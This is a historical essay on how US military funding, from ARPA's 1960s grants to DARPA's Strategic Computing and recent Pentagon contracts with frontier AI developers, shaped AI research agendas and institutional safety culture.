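# How military funding has steered the goals and safety culture of AI developers

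## Who pays for military AI and how the money reaches developers

The United States military has paid for research on artificial intelligence (AI) since the field began in the 1950s. For the first few decades it was the main funder, and university laboratories did most of the work. Since 2024 it has also been a customer of the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. People who study this history and people who work in the laboratories disagree about whether the money changed what its recipients set out to build and which risks they treated as serious.

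The Department of Defense, often called the Pentagon, pays for military AI. Since September 2025 it has also called itself the Department of War. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes the new name as a "secondary" designation that rests on an executive order. Vincent (2026) notes in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that a formal change would need an act of Congress.

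### The agencies

The Pentagon founded the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, and renamed it DARPA in the early 1970s, adding "Defense" to the name. The agency's programme managers pick topics and pay outsiders to work on them. From 1962, one of its branches, the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO), was the main funder of AI. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of public funding for computing, the agency provided most of the American support for AI research from the 1960s through the 1990s.

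The Navy's Office of Naval Research (ONR) is older than ARPA. ONR and the Air Force paid for much of the early work of Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who wrote some of the first AI programs in the 1950s. ONR still funds university AI research.

The Chief Digital and AI Office works to get AI into use across the armed forces. It grew out of a centre that the Pentagon set up in 2018, and from its creation under a December 2021 memo it answered directly to the deputy secretary of defense. In August 2025 the deputy secretary moved it down a level, under the official in charge of research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) reports that Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran the 2018 centre, took the move as a signal that AI was no longer a priority, while supporters said it would shorten the path from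 laboratory to battlefield. According to the Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW’s Innovation Ecosystem*, the research and engineering official now also oversees DARPA, so one person is in charge of both the agency that funds long-range research and the office that buys finished models.

On 13 November 2026 the Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) attributes the change to President Trump's instruction that federal agencies drop the term "artificial intelligence". The office kept its programmes and partnerships, but some information about it is no longer public. Vincent found that its new website names only two officials, and Pentagon spokespeople would not say who runs the Maven Smart System, the military's main AI platform for intelligence and command.

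### Basic research, applied research and development

The Pentagon sorts its research and development spending into numbered codes, mostly by how close the work is to a usable system. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Research, Development, Test, and Evaluation (RDT&E)* (2022) reproduces the official definitions. Basic research (6.1) seeks knowledge "without specific applications towards processes or products in mind". Applied research (6.2) looks for ways to meet "a recognized and specific need". Advanced technology development (6.3) builds components and prototypes and tests them in experiments. Later codes cover prototypes in realistic conditions, engineering before full production, and upgrades to equipment already in service.

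In a hypothetical example, a study of how neural networks recognise shapes in poor light would count as basic research. Adapting the method to aerial photographs would be applied research, and testing it on a drone in flight would be development.

Most of the Pentagon's research and development money goes to the late stages of development. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon had $143.7 billion for research, development, testing and evaluation in the 2025 fiscal year. Basic research, applied research and advanced technology development (codes 6.1 to 6.3) together received $18.9 billion, about 13 per cent, while upgrades to systems in service or close to production received $51.8 billion.

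Many academics accept military money for basic research but not for applied research, because they see a moral difference between the two. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) argue that the distinction cannot support that choice. They cite an ONR call for AI proposals that covers both kinds of work, and a "basic research" call on networked battlefield devices that also offers a path to applied funding. The official definition of basic research helps their case, since it includes the condition that the work should relate to "long-term national security needs". However, any applicant can read that condition, and if researchers can publish a finding about vision in poor light, it is as available to a hospital as to a missile designer.

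### Grants, contracts and other transactions

The money travels mostly in one of three legal forms, and the form affects how much the payer can ask for.

A research grant pays for work that researchers propose. An agency publishes a call that describes its interests, university groups answer with proposals, and officials choose among them. The recipient must deliver reports rather than a product and can usually publish. Carnegie Mellon University, which gets 42 per cent of its research funding from the Pentagon, makes freedom to publish the default for such money. Widder and colleagues note that the university also allows exceptions and permits restricted work in separate, "semi-autonomous" units.

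The government uses procurement contracts to buy goods or services, and they are heavily regulated. Officials must normally advertise the purchase, hold a competition and show that the price is reasonable. A losing bidder can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, or to a federal court.

The third form, called an "other transaction", is a binding agreement that federal law exempts from many of those procurement rules, though not from the ones on ethics and national security. The Pentagon can use it for research, for a prototype, and for production that follows a successful prototype. At the end of 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on these agreements, senior officials had to give Congress notice and a written justification for any prototype project over $500 million or follow-on production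 over $100 million.

A prototype agreement must also meet one of several conditions listed in the *Contracting Cone*, the Defense Acquisition University's guide for military buyers. One is that at least one "non-traditional" defence contractor or non-profit research institute plays a significant part. A software company new to military work will usually qualify as non-traditional. If the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon may be able to move to production without a new competition, which makes the first agreement worth more than its face value.

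Use of the form has grown fast, from 496 actions recorded by the Pentagon in the 2017 fiscal year to 4,391 in 2022. The Pentagon argues that ordinary procurement keeps out the companies with the best technology, because compliance is slow and expensive for a firm that sells mainly to civilians. Critics answer that the rules exist to keep spending visible and competitive, and some say officials also use the exemption for large traditional contractors, partly to escape oversight. Because these agreements contain fewer standard clauses, an AI company has more room to negotiate the terms, including what the military may do with its model.

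### From main patron to one customer among many

National defence accounted for 84.9 per cent of US federal research and development spending in 1955 and 83.0 per cent in 1959, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federal funding for R&D and R&D plant*. The share fell to 50.2 per cent by 1965 because civilian research and development spending rose more than sixfold from its 1959 level, while defence research and development spending rose by about a third.

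These figures combine research with development, much of it on missiles and aircraft, so they do not show the military's share of university science. But *Retreating from Science*, an economic study of the later cuts, ranks the Department of Defense among the biggest funders of university research between 1945 and 1970, and as the biggest in the physical sciences and engineering.

AI researchers had particular reason to depend on military funding because they needed large computers, which few other funders would buy for them. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh recounts that the National Science Foundation, the main civilian alternative, made few grants for computing research in those years. Although AI researchers relied heavily on military money, Haigh notes that the sums they received were small compared with spending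 on projects such as the computerised air-defence network of the 1950s.

Sixty years later the balance had tipped. Sargent and Gallo (2021), in *The Global Research and Development Landscape*, compared 1960 with 2019:

| Share of research and development spending | 1960 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Defence, within the federal total | 81% | 49% |
| Federal government, within the US total | 65% | 21% |
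| Business, within the US total | 33% | 71% |
| US defence, within the world total | 36% | 3.1% |

A change in how the government counts development explains part of the drop in the first row. The larger cause of the shift is that research spending grew in other countries and in American business, where it rose to more than fifteen times its 1960 level.

The Pentagon now buys AI that companies have already built for other customers. When the Chief Digital and AI Office announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, it called its approach "commercial-first" (CDAO, 2025). These companies have investors and large civilian businesses, so they could survive losing military contracts, which an AI laboratory in 1965 probably could not have done.

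The Pentagon still provides 46 per cent of federal money for university research in computer and information sciences, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on the research budget. Some of the people frontier developers hire will have had their training paid for with that money, whether or not their employer works with the military.

### Safety culture, usage policies and dual-use models

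Military funding might influence a developer's goals, meaning what it tries to build and for whom. It might also influence the developer's safety culture, meaning its shared habits and rules for deciding which risks count, who may object, and what stops a project.

A safety culture needs more than written rules, as the Pentagon's experience illustrates. In 2022 it created a plan for the responsible use of AI that outlines 64 efforts. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that GAO auditors found 29 of them incomplete in April 2026, and that the division in charge had filled three of its ten posts as of that February. The plan's working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, so it could not hear objections during that time. Officials told the auditors that other work had got in the way, including guidance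 on generative AI, which is itself a safety task.

A developer's usage policy is a part of its safety culture that outsiders can read. It sets out what customers may do with the developer's models, and a typical rule bans using them to design weapons. The policy cannot physically prevent a banned use, so it depends on the customer agreeing to it and on the developer being able to either see how the customer uses the model or trust the customer's word.

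Such rules are hard to write because general AI models are dual-use, meaning they serve both civilian and military purposes. The same model can summarize a long insurance file or an intelligence report without modification.

### How a funder steers

A funder can choose which problems it pays people to solve and define success, for example by setting a test that every project must pass. It can restrict publication, and it can select people by deciding whom to fund and by requiring security clearances. It can also write terms into contracts and threaten to refuse to do business with a developer. That threat is stronger the more the developer's income or reputation depends on the funder's business.

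Military funders can steer research without giving orders. A professor who needs money for students reads a call for proposals, finds the topic closest to the lab's existing work, and adds some pages on why the military should care. The students who join the project specialize in that topic. Colleagues who dislike the purpose do not apply, so the funder never has to overrule them. A company hoping for a contract may likewise revise its product plans or usage policy before any official asks.

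To look for signs that military funding steers research, Widder and colleagues gathered 7,187 documents from Pentagon funding calls between 2007 and 2023, used software to search and group them, and read a selection closely. One series of calls offers fellowships to university scientists for ambitious "blue sky" research. In 2016, its neuroscience topic covered soldiers' resilience under sleep loss and information overload, and brain–machine interfaces that could help people recover from brain injuries. In later years, the same topic asked for brain research that might inspire new kinds of AI, and for interfaces to connect soldiers to AI systems. The kind of neuroscience that could win a fellowship had changed, though nobody had instructed neuroscientists to change fields.

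This evidence shows only what the funder wanted. The study covers funding calls, not the resulting grants or papers, and is based on a close reading of selected documents rather than measurements of the whole collection. A scientist may also describe an existing project in military language, take the money and continue the same work.

The calls also show developers influencing the Pentagon, which is why Widder and colleagues write of "mutual enlistment". In 2017 and 2018, deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, already dominated academic AI. Yet in some calls from those years the Pentagon criticized the technique's "crippling fragility", and in several it refused proposals that relied on it. From about 2020 the Pentagon followed the laboratories and companies in treating deep learning as the inevitable future, though its calls still listed the technique's faults.

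## How open-ended military grants built AI research, 1958 to the early 1970s

In the late 1950s, AI research in the United States consisted of a few small groups. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the young mathematicians John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky started an AI project in 1957 or 1958 after meeting the head of a military-funded electronics laboratory in a hallway. McCarthy told William Aspray in *An Interview with John McCarthy* (1989) that they asked for a room, a keypunch and two programmers. They also got six graduate students, because the laboratory had agreed to support six mathematicians and did not know what to do with them.

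IBM, the obvious commercial sponsor, had done some of the earliest work on AI but stopped in about 1959. McCarthy had heard that the company thought machines as smart as people were bad for its image.

### How Licklider's office chose its laboratories

ARPA came to AI through a military problem. The Kennedy administration wanted better "command and control", the means by which commanders learn what is happening, make decisions and send orders. In June 1961 the Pentagon gave ARPA the job, and ARPA commissioned a study. *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO* (Kita, 2003) reports that the study made automated command and control the ultimate goal. The study also warned that people commonly overrated what computers could do, and it recommended basic research on problem solving, learning and decision making.

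ARPA opened IPTO in 1962 and hired J.C.R. Licklider to run it. He was a psychologist who had worked on air defence at MIT, then taken up computing at Bolt, Beranek and Newman, a consulting firm. In *J. C. R. Licklider Interview* (Aspray and Norberg, 1988), he recalled starting that October with one secretary and a budget of about $14 million. At least half of it was already committed to the System Development Corporation, which studied command and control. He hoped to spread the rest over about ten laboratories. He thought each needed at least $300,000 for a computer and people to run it, and he wanted at least one to get well over a million. He also wanted to commit money three years ahead, because he did not expect to stay long.

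Licklider picked people first. When he hired psychologists years earlier, his rule was to take anyone who scored 85 or better on a standard test of analogies. He could not set professors a test, so he relied on reputation, talks he had heard at conferences and the word of people he trusted. Edward Feigenbaum was a little-known assistant professor at Berkeley when Licklider turned up and suggested that he start an AI project. In *An Interview with Edward Feigenbaum* (Aspray, 1989), Feigenbaum guessed that Simon and Newell had recommended him.

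Officially, a government manager could only respond to proposals. Licklider worked around this by touring universities and asking whether anyone wanted a surplus air-defence computer. Nobody did, but the conversations led to proposals from MIT, Harvard, Berkeley, Stanford and others. When he liked a proposal, ARPA issued an order, and another military office, such as ONR, wrote the contract and followed up on progress reports. Licklider believed that one award went from idea to contract in two weeks.

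Licklider did not need outside experts to approve an award. He hesitated over McCarthy's first proposal from Stanford because the two had been close at BBN. McCarthy suggested sending it out for review, but Licklider eventually gave him a small contract without doing so.

This was partly favouritism, but peer review had its own problem in such a new field. Feigenbaum later sat on an advisory board at the National Science Foundation (NSF), where reviewers of computer science proposals disagreed so much that scores averaged about three on a scale of one to five. In established disciplines, winning proposals mostly scored near the top. A funder that relied on such averages would have had trouble backing anything ambitious in AI.

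ARPA's grants were also much larger than the NSF's. Feigenbaum recalled that a typical NSF grant in the 1960s was $25,000 to $35,000, which might pay for one researcher, a student and part of a professor's salary. His own group, small by ARPA's standards, was asking ARPA for about $200,000 a year when Licklider, who served a second term as director in 1974 and 1975, told him to double it. Renewing a grant from the National Institutes of Health, his other large funder, took half a year of work, while renewing ARPA money mostly meant keeping the office informed about his work.

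ARPA asked for little in return. Feigenbaum described the early proposals as "little more than a handshake," short statements of what the researchers thought important and roughly how they would go about it. He insisted that the technical content came entirely from the researchers. Licklider, however, said he had practically written a few proposals himself because the researchers could not see why they needed milestones. ARPA occasionally complained that McCarthy's reports were late, but when he sent them in, he saw no evidence that anyone read them.

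### MIT, Stanford and Carnegie

Licklider's first big award went to MIT in 1963 for Project MAC, which was to develop time-sharing. Time-sharing lets many people work directly with one large computer at once, each at a separate terminal, instead of handing in a stack of punch cards and waiting for the printout. The National Research Council puts the project's budget at $2.3 million a year, with about $770,000 of that going to AI research with few specific objectives.

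Licklider did set conditions. He knew that many people in the Pentagon would read MIT's proposal, so he wanted it to be "statesmanly" and to promise interactive computing and time-sharing. He wanted assurances that good people would work on the project, and a summer study to bring in researchers from across the industry. He also wanted MIT staff to take time off from their research to advise other contractors, though he kept that out of the written proposal. MIT could otherwise choose its own projects, as long as they included AI.

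Stanford's laboratory grew out of McCarthy's small contract. He had moved there in 1962 and soon found his computer too small for the AI he wanted to build, which stored knowledge as statements in logic and needed a large memory. After Ivan Sutherland succeeded Licklider in 1964, McCarthy asked for a much bigger machine, which he reckoned cost about as much as employing one person for 30 years. In 1965 IPTO raised Stanford's allocation, which paid for better computing and five team projects. McCarthy had little to do with the university's administration. By his own account, he announced the laboratory and appointed himself director.

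IPTO supported computer science as a whole at the Carnegie Institute of Technology (later Carnegie Mellon University), where Simon and Newell worked, under the label "center of excellence", with no separate budget for AI. Newell wrote in 1984 that ARPA had let them "build excellence in information processing in whatever fashion we thought best", on a scale beyond anything they had imagined. Haigh notes in Communications of the ACM that Carnegie at first ranked below the other two, but that by the 1970s it had substantial ARPA funding and the university's standing had risen with it.

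### What this patronage favoured

Haigh repeats a report that ARPA spent more on AI than the rest of the world put together, and that most of it went to MIT and Stanford. The concentration was deliberate, because Licklider thought a lone group would struggle to be believed, while several groups in one city would reinforce each other, as they did around MIT. He wanted similar clusters in California and had vague plans for Texas or the Midwest that he never carried out.

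Feigenbaum thought ARPA cared only about excellence, but he conceded that outsiders saw an "in" group and an "out" group, with students of Newell, Simon, Minsky or MIT's Robert Fano on the inside. People also moved between ARPA and the laboratories. Licklider came from MIT's circle and later returned to MIT and ran Project MAC, though while at ARPA he avoided funding BBN, his former employer. McCarthy's example of an outside group was the University of Texas at Austin, where Woody Bledsoe worked on theorem-proving programs. As far as McCarthy knew, it was the earliest group interested in AI that never got ARPA money.

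Licklider also directed money towards his own idea of what computers were for. He wanted people and machines to think together, and he believed that time-sharing would make this possible. Eight of the first nine organisations that IPTO funded in 1963 worked on time-sharing, although the study that led to the office's creation had not mentioned it. Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), had asked for money to build an interactive workstation around a local computer. Licklider funded him but told him to connect a display to the System Development Corporation's machine, hundreds of kilometres away, and use its planned time-sharing system. Engelbart later called the first year very unproductive.

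The leading AI laboratories took the symbolic approach, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the computer reasons from them. Minsky, McCarthy, Newell and Simon all preferred it to neural networks, which learn from examples. Four of the first nine organisations received money for AI: the groups at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie, and the System Development Corporation, for work that included heuristic programming, or programs that search for solutions by rules of thumb. The military as a whole had not rejected neural networks, since the Navy funded the best-known early one, Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, at a university laboratory. But the large, long-running ARPA contracts went to people who thought symbols were more promising, and those people trained the next generation of researchers. It is hard to say how much this delayed neural networks, since the computers of the time would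 have limited them anyway.

ARPA also made it respectable to aim at general machine intelligence. Licklider's expectations were modest. In a 1958 report to the Air Force, he estimated that it would take 10 to 20 years before machines alone could do much thinking of military significance, and in 1960 he acknowledged that it might take 500. He supported AI because he thought talented young researchers were eager to work on it and it would help people use computers in the meantime. But his grants gave the more ambitious researchers large machines, graduate students and a place in the university at a time when IBM had withdrawn and, according to Licklider, most other military funders were afraid they could not defend such work.

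### Did the money come without strings?

*The computer got it wrong* (Searson, 2022), an undergraduate thesis that draws on McCarthy's papers, sums up his view of military funding as "no strings attached". McCarthy made a narrower claim to Aspray, that once the laboratory had the money, ARPA "never criticized or attempted to influence what we did with it". He later read the transcript and found very few errors, though he thought some of his answers had been too sketchy (McCarthy, 1990). In the interview he was recalling events from 25 years earlier, and he had some reason to be generous because the same agency still paid for nearly all his research.

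Other accounts support him on what happened after an award. Feigenbaum said he could have switched to a new problem halfway through the year without anyone questioning it. McCarthy said ARPA sometimes cut an item from a proposal and reduced the budget, but his group then spent what it received more or less as it liked.

But McCarthy's claim leaves out how ARPA chose which work to fund, and the funder's wishes mattered a good deal in those choices. Engelbart's case is one example, and the System Development Corporation is another. Licklider disliked its reliance on older methods, so he trimmed its budget a little and paid an outsider to convert its programmers to time-sharing. He admitted that this was "cheating a little bit", because they had every right to a vision of their own. In both cases, the conditions on the funding tied the researchers to Licklider's ideas about computing and had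 little to do with weapons.

Licklider was responsible for justifying the research in military terms, and that justification mostly stayed inside the Pentagon. Officials near the secretary of defense thought he was running a command-and-control office, and he got them to say "interactive computing" instead whenever he could. He argued that soldiers, businesses and scientists all needed the same thing from computers, at least in general terms. "I did not feel much pressure to make a military case for anything," he told Aspray and Norberg, though he added that he would have had to be more specific if he had stayed longer. He guessed that ARPA's director, who was spending $50 million or $100 million on nuclear warheads, considered $10 million or $15 million for computing a minor expense.

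Historians read Licklider's written case for AI differently. According to the National Research Council, he called AI central to ARPA's mission in a 1964 paper because it was a key to advanced command-and-control systems. Kita quotes the same paper but reads him as claiming only that AI researchers happened to be working on problems that were also basic to command and control, so their results might prove useful. The quoted passages fit Kita's reading better. Either way, "command and control" was broad enough to cover theorem proving and language, which is probably why researchers rarely noticed it.

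Some laboratories used military language themselves. SRI started its AI centre in 1966 to develop "automatons capable of gathering, processing, and transmitting information in a hostile environment". It built Shakey, a robot whose development led to lasting advances in planning and computer vision. The goal in a 1968 Stanford project description was to build combinations of computer, camera and mechanical hand that would be better than humans for some purposes, for example because they were faster or "more expendable".

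Searson argues that such aims reflected the Pentagon's, and suggests a possible link to autonomous weapons. The wording does suit a military reader. But the same researchers proposed an automatic laboratory for Mars, where expendability is just as useful, and McCarthy gave a scientific reason for his interest in robots. He thought machine vision researchers were too satisfied with programs that only labelled an object, whereas a robot that has to pick the object up needs a description of its shape and parts. In his first proposal, he promised a robot that would assemble an electronics kit within a couple of years. These documents show that the laboratory's interests overlapped with the Pentagon's, but not that the Pentagon created them.

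Open-ended grants depended on officials who were willing to leave the link between research and military use vague. McCarthy recalled that in about 1970 ARPA began to ask what his laboratory would do for it in the next two years. He said it also claimed to have abolished robotics because it wanted "things that go bang". ARPA's director, Steve Lukasik, asked what AI had done for him lately. Feigenbaum helped to write a long answer that relied heavily on DENDRAL, his group's program for working out the structure of chemical compounds. Congress was also restricting what the military could fund, through the Mansfield Amendment. McCarthy's group kept its robots by finding another justification, which he could no longer remember in 1989. When ARPA began asking these questions, the laboratories had large staffs and expensive machines and almost nobody else to pay for them, so they could hardly refuse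 to answer.

### Who considered misuse or failure

None of the conditions Licklider recalled setting for MIT concerned misuse. When Aspray and Norberg asked what kinds of research he had funded, he listed subjects such as operating systems, graphics, databases and displays, but nothing on the consequences of the technology. People may have discussed those consequences informally and left no record. But in their interviews, Licklider, McCarthy and Feigenbaum do not describe any person or committee responsible for asking what the research might be used for, or able to stop a project on those grounds.

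People did think about failure, but as machines breaking down or users getting in each other's way. The 1961 study that led to IPTO recommended research on making computers more dependable. Licklider wrote in 1960 about ways to keep the users of a shared computer from "clobbering" one another's programs. The fiercest objection to a project that McCarthy remembered at MIT's AI laboratory came from researchers who were used to having the whole computer to themselves. They threatened to destroy it if anyone introduced time-sharing.

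McCarthy privately thought about misuse. In an unpublished manuscript on technology and society, he proposed street cameras whose recordings people could view only "in case of trouble". He wrote that the best way to solve a moral problem was to turn it into a technical one. When student and faculty groups invited him in 1972 to discuss war-related research at Stanford, he replied that he would come and defend the propriety of his project.

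Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM that the programmers in Minsky's MIT laboratory were absorbed in their own work even as antiwar protests forced them behind locked doors. Minsky argued that money from the Department of Defense was less intellectually corrosive than money from the Commerce or Education departments would have been. His claim concerned academic freedom and did not address what the Pentagon might do with the results. Evidence on how ARPA treated its contractors in the 1960s gives the claim some support.

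Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, did raise that question. He had benefited from the same patron, since Project MAC helped pay for ELIZA, the program that made him famous in 1966. ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by turning a user's typed sentences into questions. Weizenbaum was disturbed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists saw it as a step towards automated therapy.

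In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that computers should not do some things even if they can. He objected to giving them work that depends on respect and understanding between people, such as a therapist's or a judge's. He also objected to applications that met no pressing human need and could have irreversible and unforeseeable side effects. His main example of such an application was speech recognition, which ARPA was then funding. He expected that mainly governments and large companies would be able to afford it, and that it would make conversations much easier to monitor. He had also learned that the Navy hoped to control ships by voice. He considered this a step towards an automated battlefield and saw no reason to advise his students to help.

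Licklider's recollections support part of this worry. He used speech recognition to illustrate how military and scientific interests diverge once a project becomes specific. A scientist wants a machine that can follow continuous speech, he said, while a military or intelligence user wants one that picks out a few critical words, such as "Secretary of Defense". He added that a project with both features would satisfy both. A student could therefore work on an interesting problem in linguistics and contribute to a listening device without changing the research.

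McCarthy replied in a review titled "An Unreasonable Book". He called Weizenbaum's book moralistic and incoherent, and warned that moralising which is both vehement and vague invites abuse by people in authority. He argued that computer therapy would be moral if it cured people, though computer science was not yet capable of it. His complaint about vagueness has some force, because researchers could disagree endlessly about which needs are pressing and which side effects are foreseeable. Weizenbaum answered that each scientist had to make that judgement personally and be willing to turn work down, which was easier for a tenured professor than for a graduate student paid from the contract.

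## How directed programmes wrote military goals into research

The Mansfield Amendment, section 203 of a 1969 U.S. defence spending law (*Public Law 91-121*), barred the Pentagon from paying for any research project without a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The rule applied only to money that the same law authorised, so it lasted only for fiscal year 1970. But ARPA kept asking researchers to show military value, and by the mid-1980s it was steering AI research towards a driverless scout vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and planning software for admirals.

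### What the Mansfield Amendment changed

Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader in the Senate, wanted the military to pay for less university research. *Congress Requires Relevance for DOD Research* reported his argument in Physics Today in February 1970. By his figures, the Pentagon was about to spend $311 million on basic research of the kind universities do, compared with the NSF's $277 million. He proposed cutting the military's spending to a quarter of the NSF's by the middle of 1971. Civilian agencies could make up the difference, or the country could do less research, which he thought "would not be a national calamity".

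John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, said that Mansfield's figure included a good deal of applied and classified work. He also argued that the Pentagon needed fairly basic work in fields such as sensors, oceanography and computer science, and that its officials had to stay close to the researchers to spot useful results early. He said the NSF would be an "unnecessary and ineffective middleman" unless its staff attended the same military briefings.

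His deputy, Donald MacArthur, saw that the rule would be hard to apply. He told the magazine that it was very difficult to connect a project to a specific military function in one step, "but I could show it in three steps".

Reviewers had to decide for themselves how many steps to allow. GAO's *Implementation Of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, an audit that Mansfield requested, shows how widely they differed. The first two levels of Navy reviewers rejected five of 200 physics projects, and their superiors raised the total to 47. The Navy dropped a study of diet and tooth decay after 14 years because most sailors do not serve for long. The Air Force stopped funding a study of migrating swans, which it had funded to prevent collisions with aircraft. In all, the services rejected 434 of about 6,600 projects, but these accounted for only about 2 per cent of that year's research money.

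ARPA reviewed about 400 projects and rejected none. It asked for at least one possible military application per project. Its director said he had already turned the agency towards defence in 1967 and 1968. The auditors doubted that some of the projects qualified, including a $9.6 million effort to build computing tools for behavioural scientists. Officials in the armed services told the auditors that nearly any project could count as relevant if it was described with "the proper phrases".

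In October 1970, the U.S. Congress relaxed the test with *Public Law 91-441*. A project now needed only to have, in the secretary of defense's opinion, "a potential relationship to a military function or operation".

*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) describes the original amendment as a ban on basic research, which the amendment's wording does not support. The book argues more persuasively that the Pentagon changed its procedures to fit the amendment's strict test and kept the changes after Congress dropped the test. At ARPA, every request for a new or extended project had to include a section on military relevance. Lawrence Roberts, who became IPTO's director in 1969, recalled that he had to fund more development relative to research so that he could defend the mix. In its submissions to Congress on AI, his office aimed to stress the possible impact, "not the theoretical considerations".

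Roberts also gave AI a formal programme with its own budget line, which made it easier for outsiders to question. According to the National Research Council, funding for MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon hardly fell, but ARPA wanted more interim reports and more tangible results. The laboratories therefore lost some of their freedom in using the money.

### Speech Understanding Research

In 1971 Roberts started Speech Understanding Research, a programme to build a computer that could follow continuous speech. He wanted it to handle 10,000 English words from any speaker. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences had advised against the project, and Roberts recalled the committee's chairman, J.R. Pierce of Bell Laboratories, saying that a computer could never understand human speech.

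Roberts's advisers, who included Newell and Licklider, cut the target to one they thought researchers could reach in five years. The system would have to recognise 1,000 words on a restricted subject, from a limited number of speakers in a quiet room. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and planned a second five-year phase. The main contracts went to Carnegie Mellon, BBN, SRI, the System Development Corporation and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory.

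Five years later, Carnegie Mellon demonstrated two systems and BBN one. Nobody tested a fourth, which SRI and the System Development Corporation had built together. Carnegie Mellon's HARPY came closest to the target and may have beaten it. But DARPA, as the agency was called from 1972, had not settled the test details at the start, and people in the agency and the laboratories disagreed about whether HARPY had passed. DARPA ended the programme without paying for the second phase.

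By then the agency had a director who took targets very seriously. George Heilmeier, an electrical engineer from the electronics company RCA, took over in 1975. He mocked DARPA as "NSF West" because he thought it had drifted into funding science for its own sake. According to Roland and Shiman, he asked six questions about every proposal:

- What are the limits of current practice?
- What is the current state of the technology?
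- What is new about these ideas?
- How would we measure success?
- What are the milestones and "mid-term" exams?
- How will I know you are making progress?

A group of AI researchers visited Heilmeier and, as he recalled, told him his job was to get money to good people without asking questions. He called this irresponsible. When people said AI was too complicated to explain to outsiders, he studied the material himself. He concluded that the researchers wanted "a cashier's booth set up in the Pentagon".

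Heilmeier's position had some merit, because in the 1960s a researcher's reputation with Licklider could take the place of a plan, which put anyone Licklider had not met at a disadvantage. Roland and Shiman write that, by all accounts, Heilmeier forced some useful reforms on the field. He also shifted it towards applied research. In the early 1970s IPTO spent about 60 per cent of its budget on basic research and 40 per cent on applied research. By the end of the decade the shares had roughly reversed, and because Heilmeier held the total budget flat, basic research lost money as well as status. DARPA also moved funds out of robotics, partly in response to a sceptical British report on AI by the mathematician James Lighthill. This hurt SRI, which had committed itself heavily to robots.

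Speech research was among the areas that lost funding. Roland and Shiman say Heilmeier cut it because it missed its benchmarks, but the National Research Council is less sure that it missed them. Licklider thought the programme had met its main objectives but had failed to produce "a conspicuously good demonstrable device". If he was right, a convincing demonstration mattered more than meeting the agreed targets. Other observers concluded that short-term milestones can kill a young field before it matures.

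The programme also produced some evidence in favour of fixed targets. Most speech researchers were trying to give computers knowledge of grammar and of what a speaker was likely to mean. At Carnegie Mellon, two graduate students, James and Janet Baker, relied instead on the probability that one sound or word would follow another. Their system, DRAGON, was the forerunner of HARPY. Their approach was far from the mainstream of AI at Carnegie Mellon but soon began to outperform its competitors. A numerical target can help an unfashionable method because the method can meet it without the approval of established researchers. The Bakers later founded Dragon Systems, whose dictation software reached the mass market in 1997.

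When DARPA returned to speech research on a large scale in 1984, its managers agreed the tests with researchers beforehand and held them every year. Groups from other countries took part, including some that DARPA did not fund. Everyone quickly adopted whichever technique had scored best. The National Research Council credits the tests with spreading good methods fast, but adds that they may have narrowed the range of methods people tried. Widder and colleagues make a similar point about language research, citing a 2023 study, co-written by two of them, of how the Pentagon's move from "patient" funding to benchmarks changed that field's culture.

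### Strategic Computing and the "pull" of applications

In 1983 DARPA announced Strategic Computing, a plan to spend $1 billion over ten years on machine intelligence and the computers to run it. The idea came from Robert Kahn, who had run IPTO since 1979. He believed that microchips, AI and parallel computers, which divide a problem among many processors, were all close to major advances. Japan's 1981 announcement of a rival project, the Fifth Generation, added to his urgency. Kahn wanted to build the basic technology and then "push" it out into the world to find uses for it.

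DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, did not think he could sell a "technology base" to Congress. He thought the phrase meant little to anyone outside computing, and that politicians would want to know which new military capabilities they were buying and when. Kahn considered it foolish to promise particular machines before anyone had done the research, but he eventually gave way. This account comes from a Good Science Project essay on how DARPA served its military customers, which draws heavily on Roland and Shiman.

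Under Cooper's plan, military applications would "pull" the technology along. DARPA would first choose a system that one of the armed services might want, then work out what that system required, such as a computer of a certain speed and size or a program that could understand a certain number of spoken words. These requirements became targets for the more basic research, and demonstrations on fixed dates would show whether the work was on schedule. The plan called for programs that could understand 10,000 spoken words in an office or 500 in a noisy place, and DARPA set many such targets with the applications in mind.

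In practice, the three applications influenced the research less than the plan implied. The DARPA managers who funded chips, speech and vision did not answer to the managers of the applications. They were supposed to keep the applications in mind but decided for themselves how to spend their money.

The programme greatly increased federal spending on AI. The National Research Council gives these figures, in millions of dollars, with Strategic Computing included:

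| Federal funding for AI research | 1984 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research, all agencies | 44.1 | 86.0 |
| Applied research, all agencies | 61.5 | 188.0 |
| Basic research, DARPA only | 21.6 | 36.0 |
| Applied research, DARPA only | 56.0 | 151.0 |

Funding for basic research nearly doubled, while funding for applied research tripled. These labels are somewhat arbitrary, since DARPA budgeted all of Strategic Computing as applied work, although some of it was fairly fundamental. The change in who received the money is clearer. About 60 per cent of the programme's funds went to industry, and more than 20 of the 30 main contractors working on software or AI were established defence companies.

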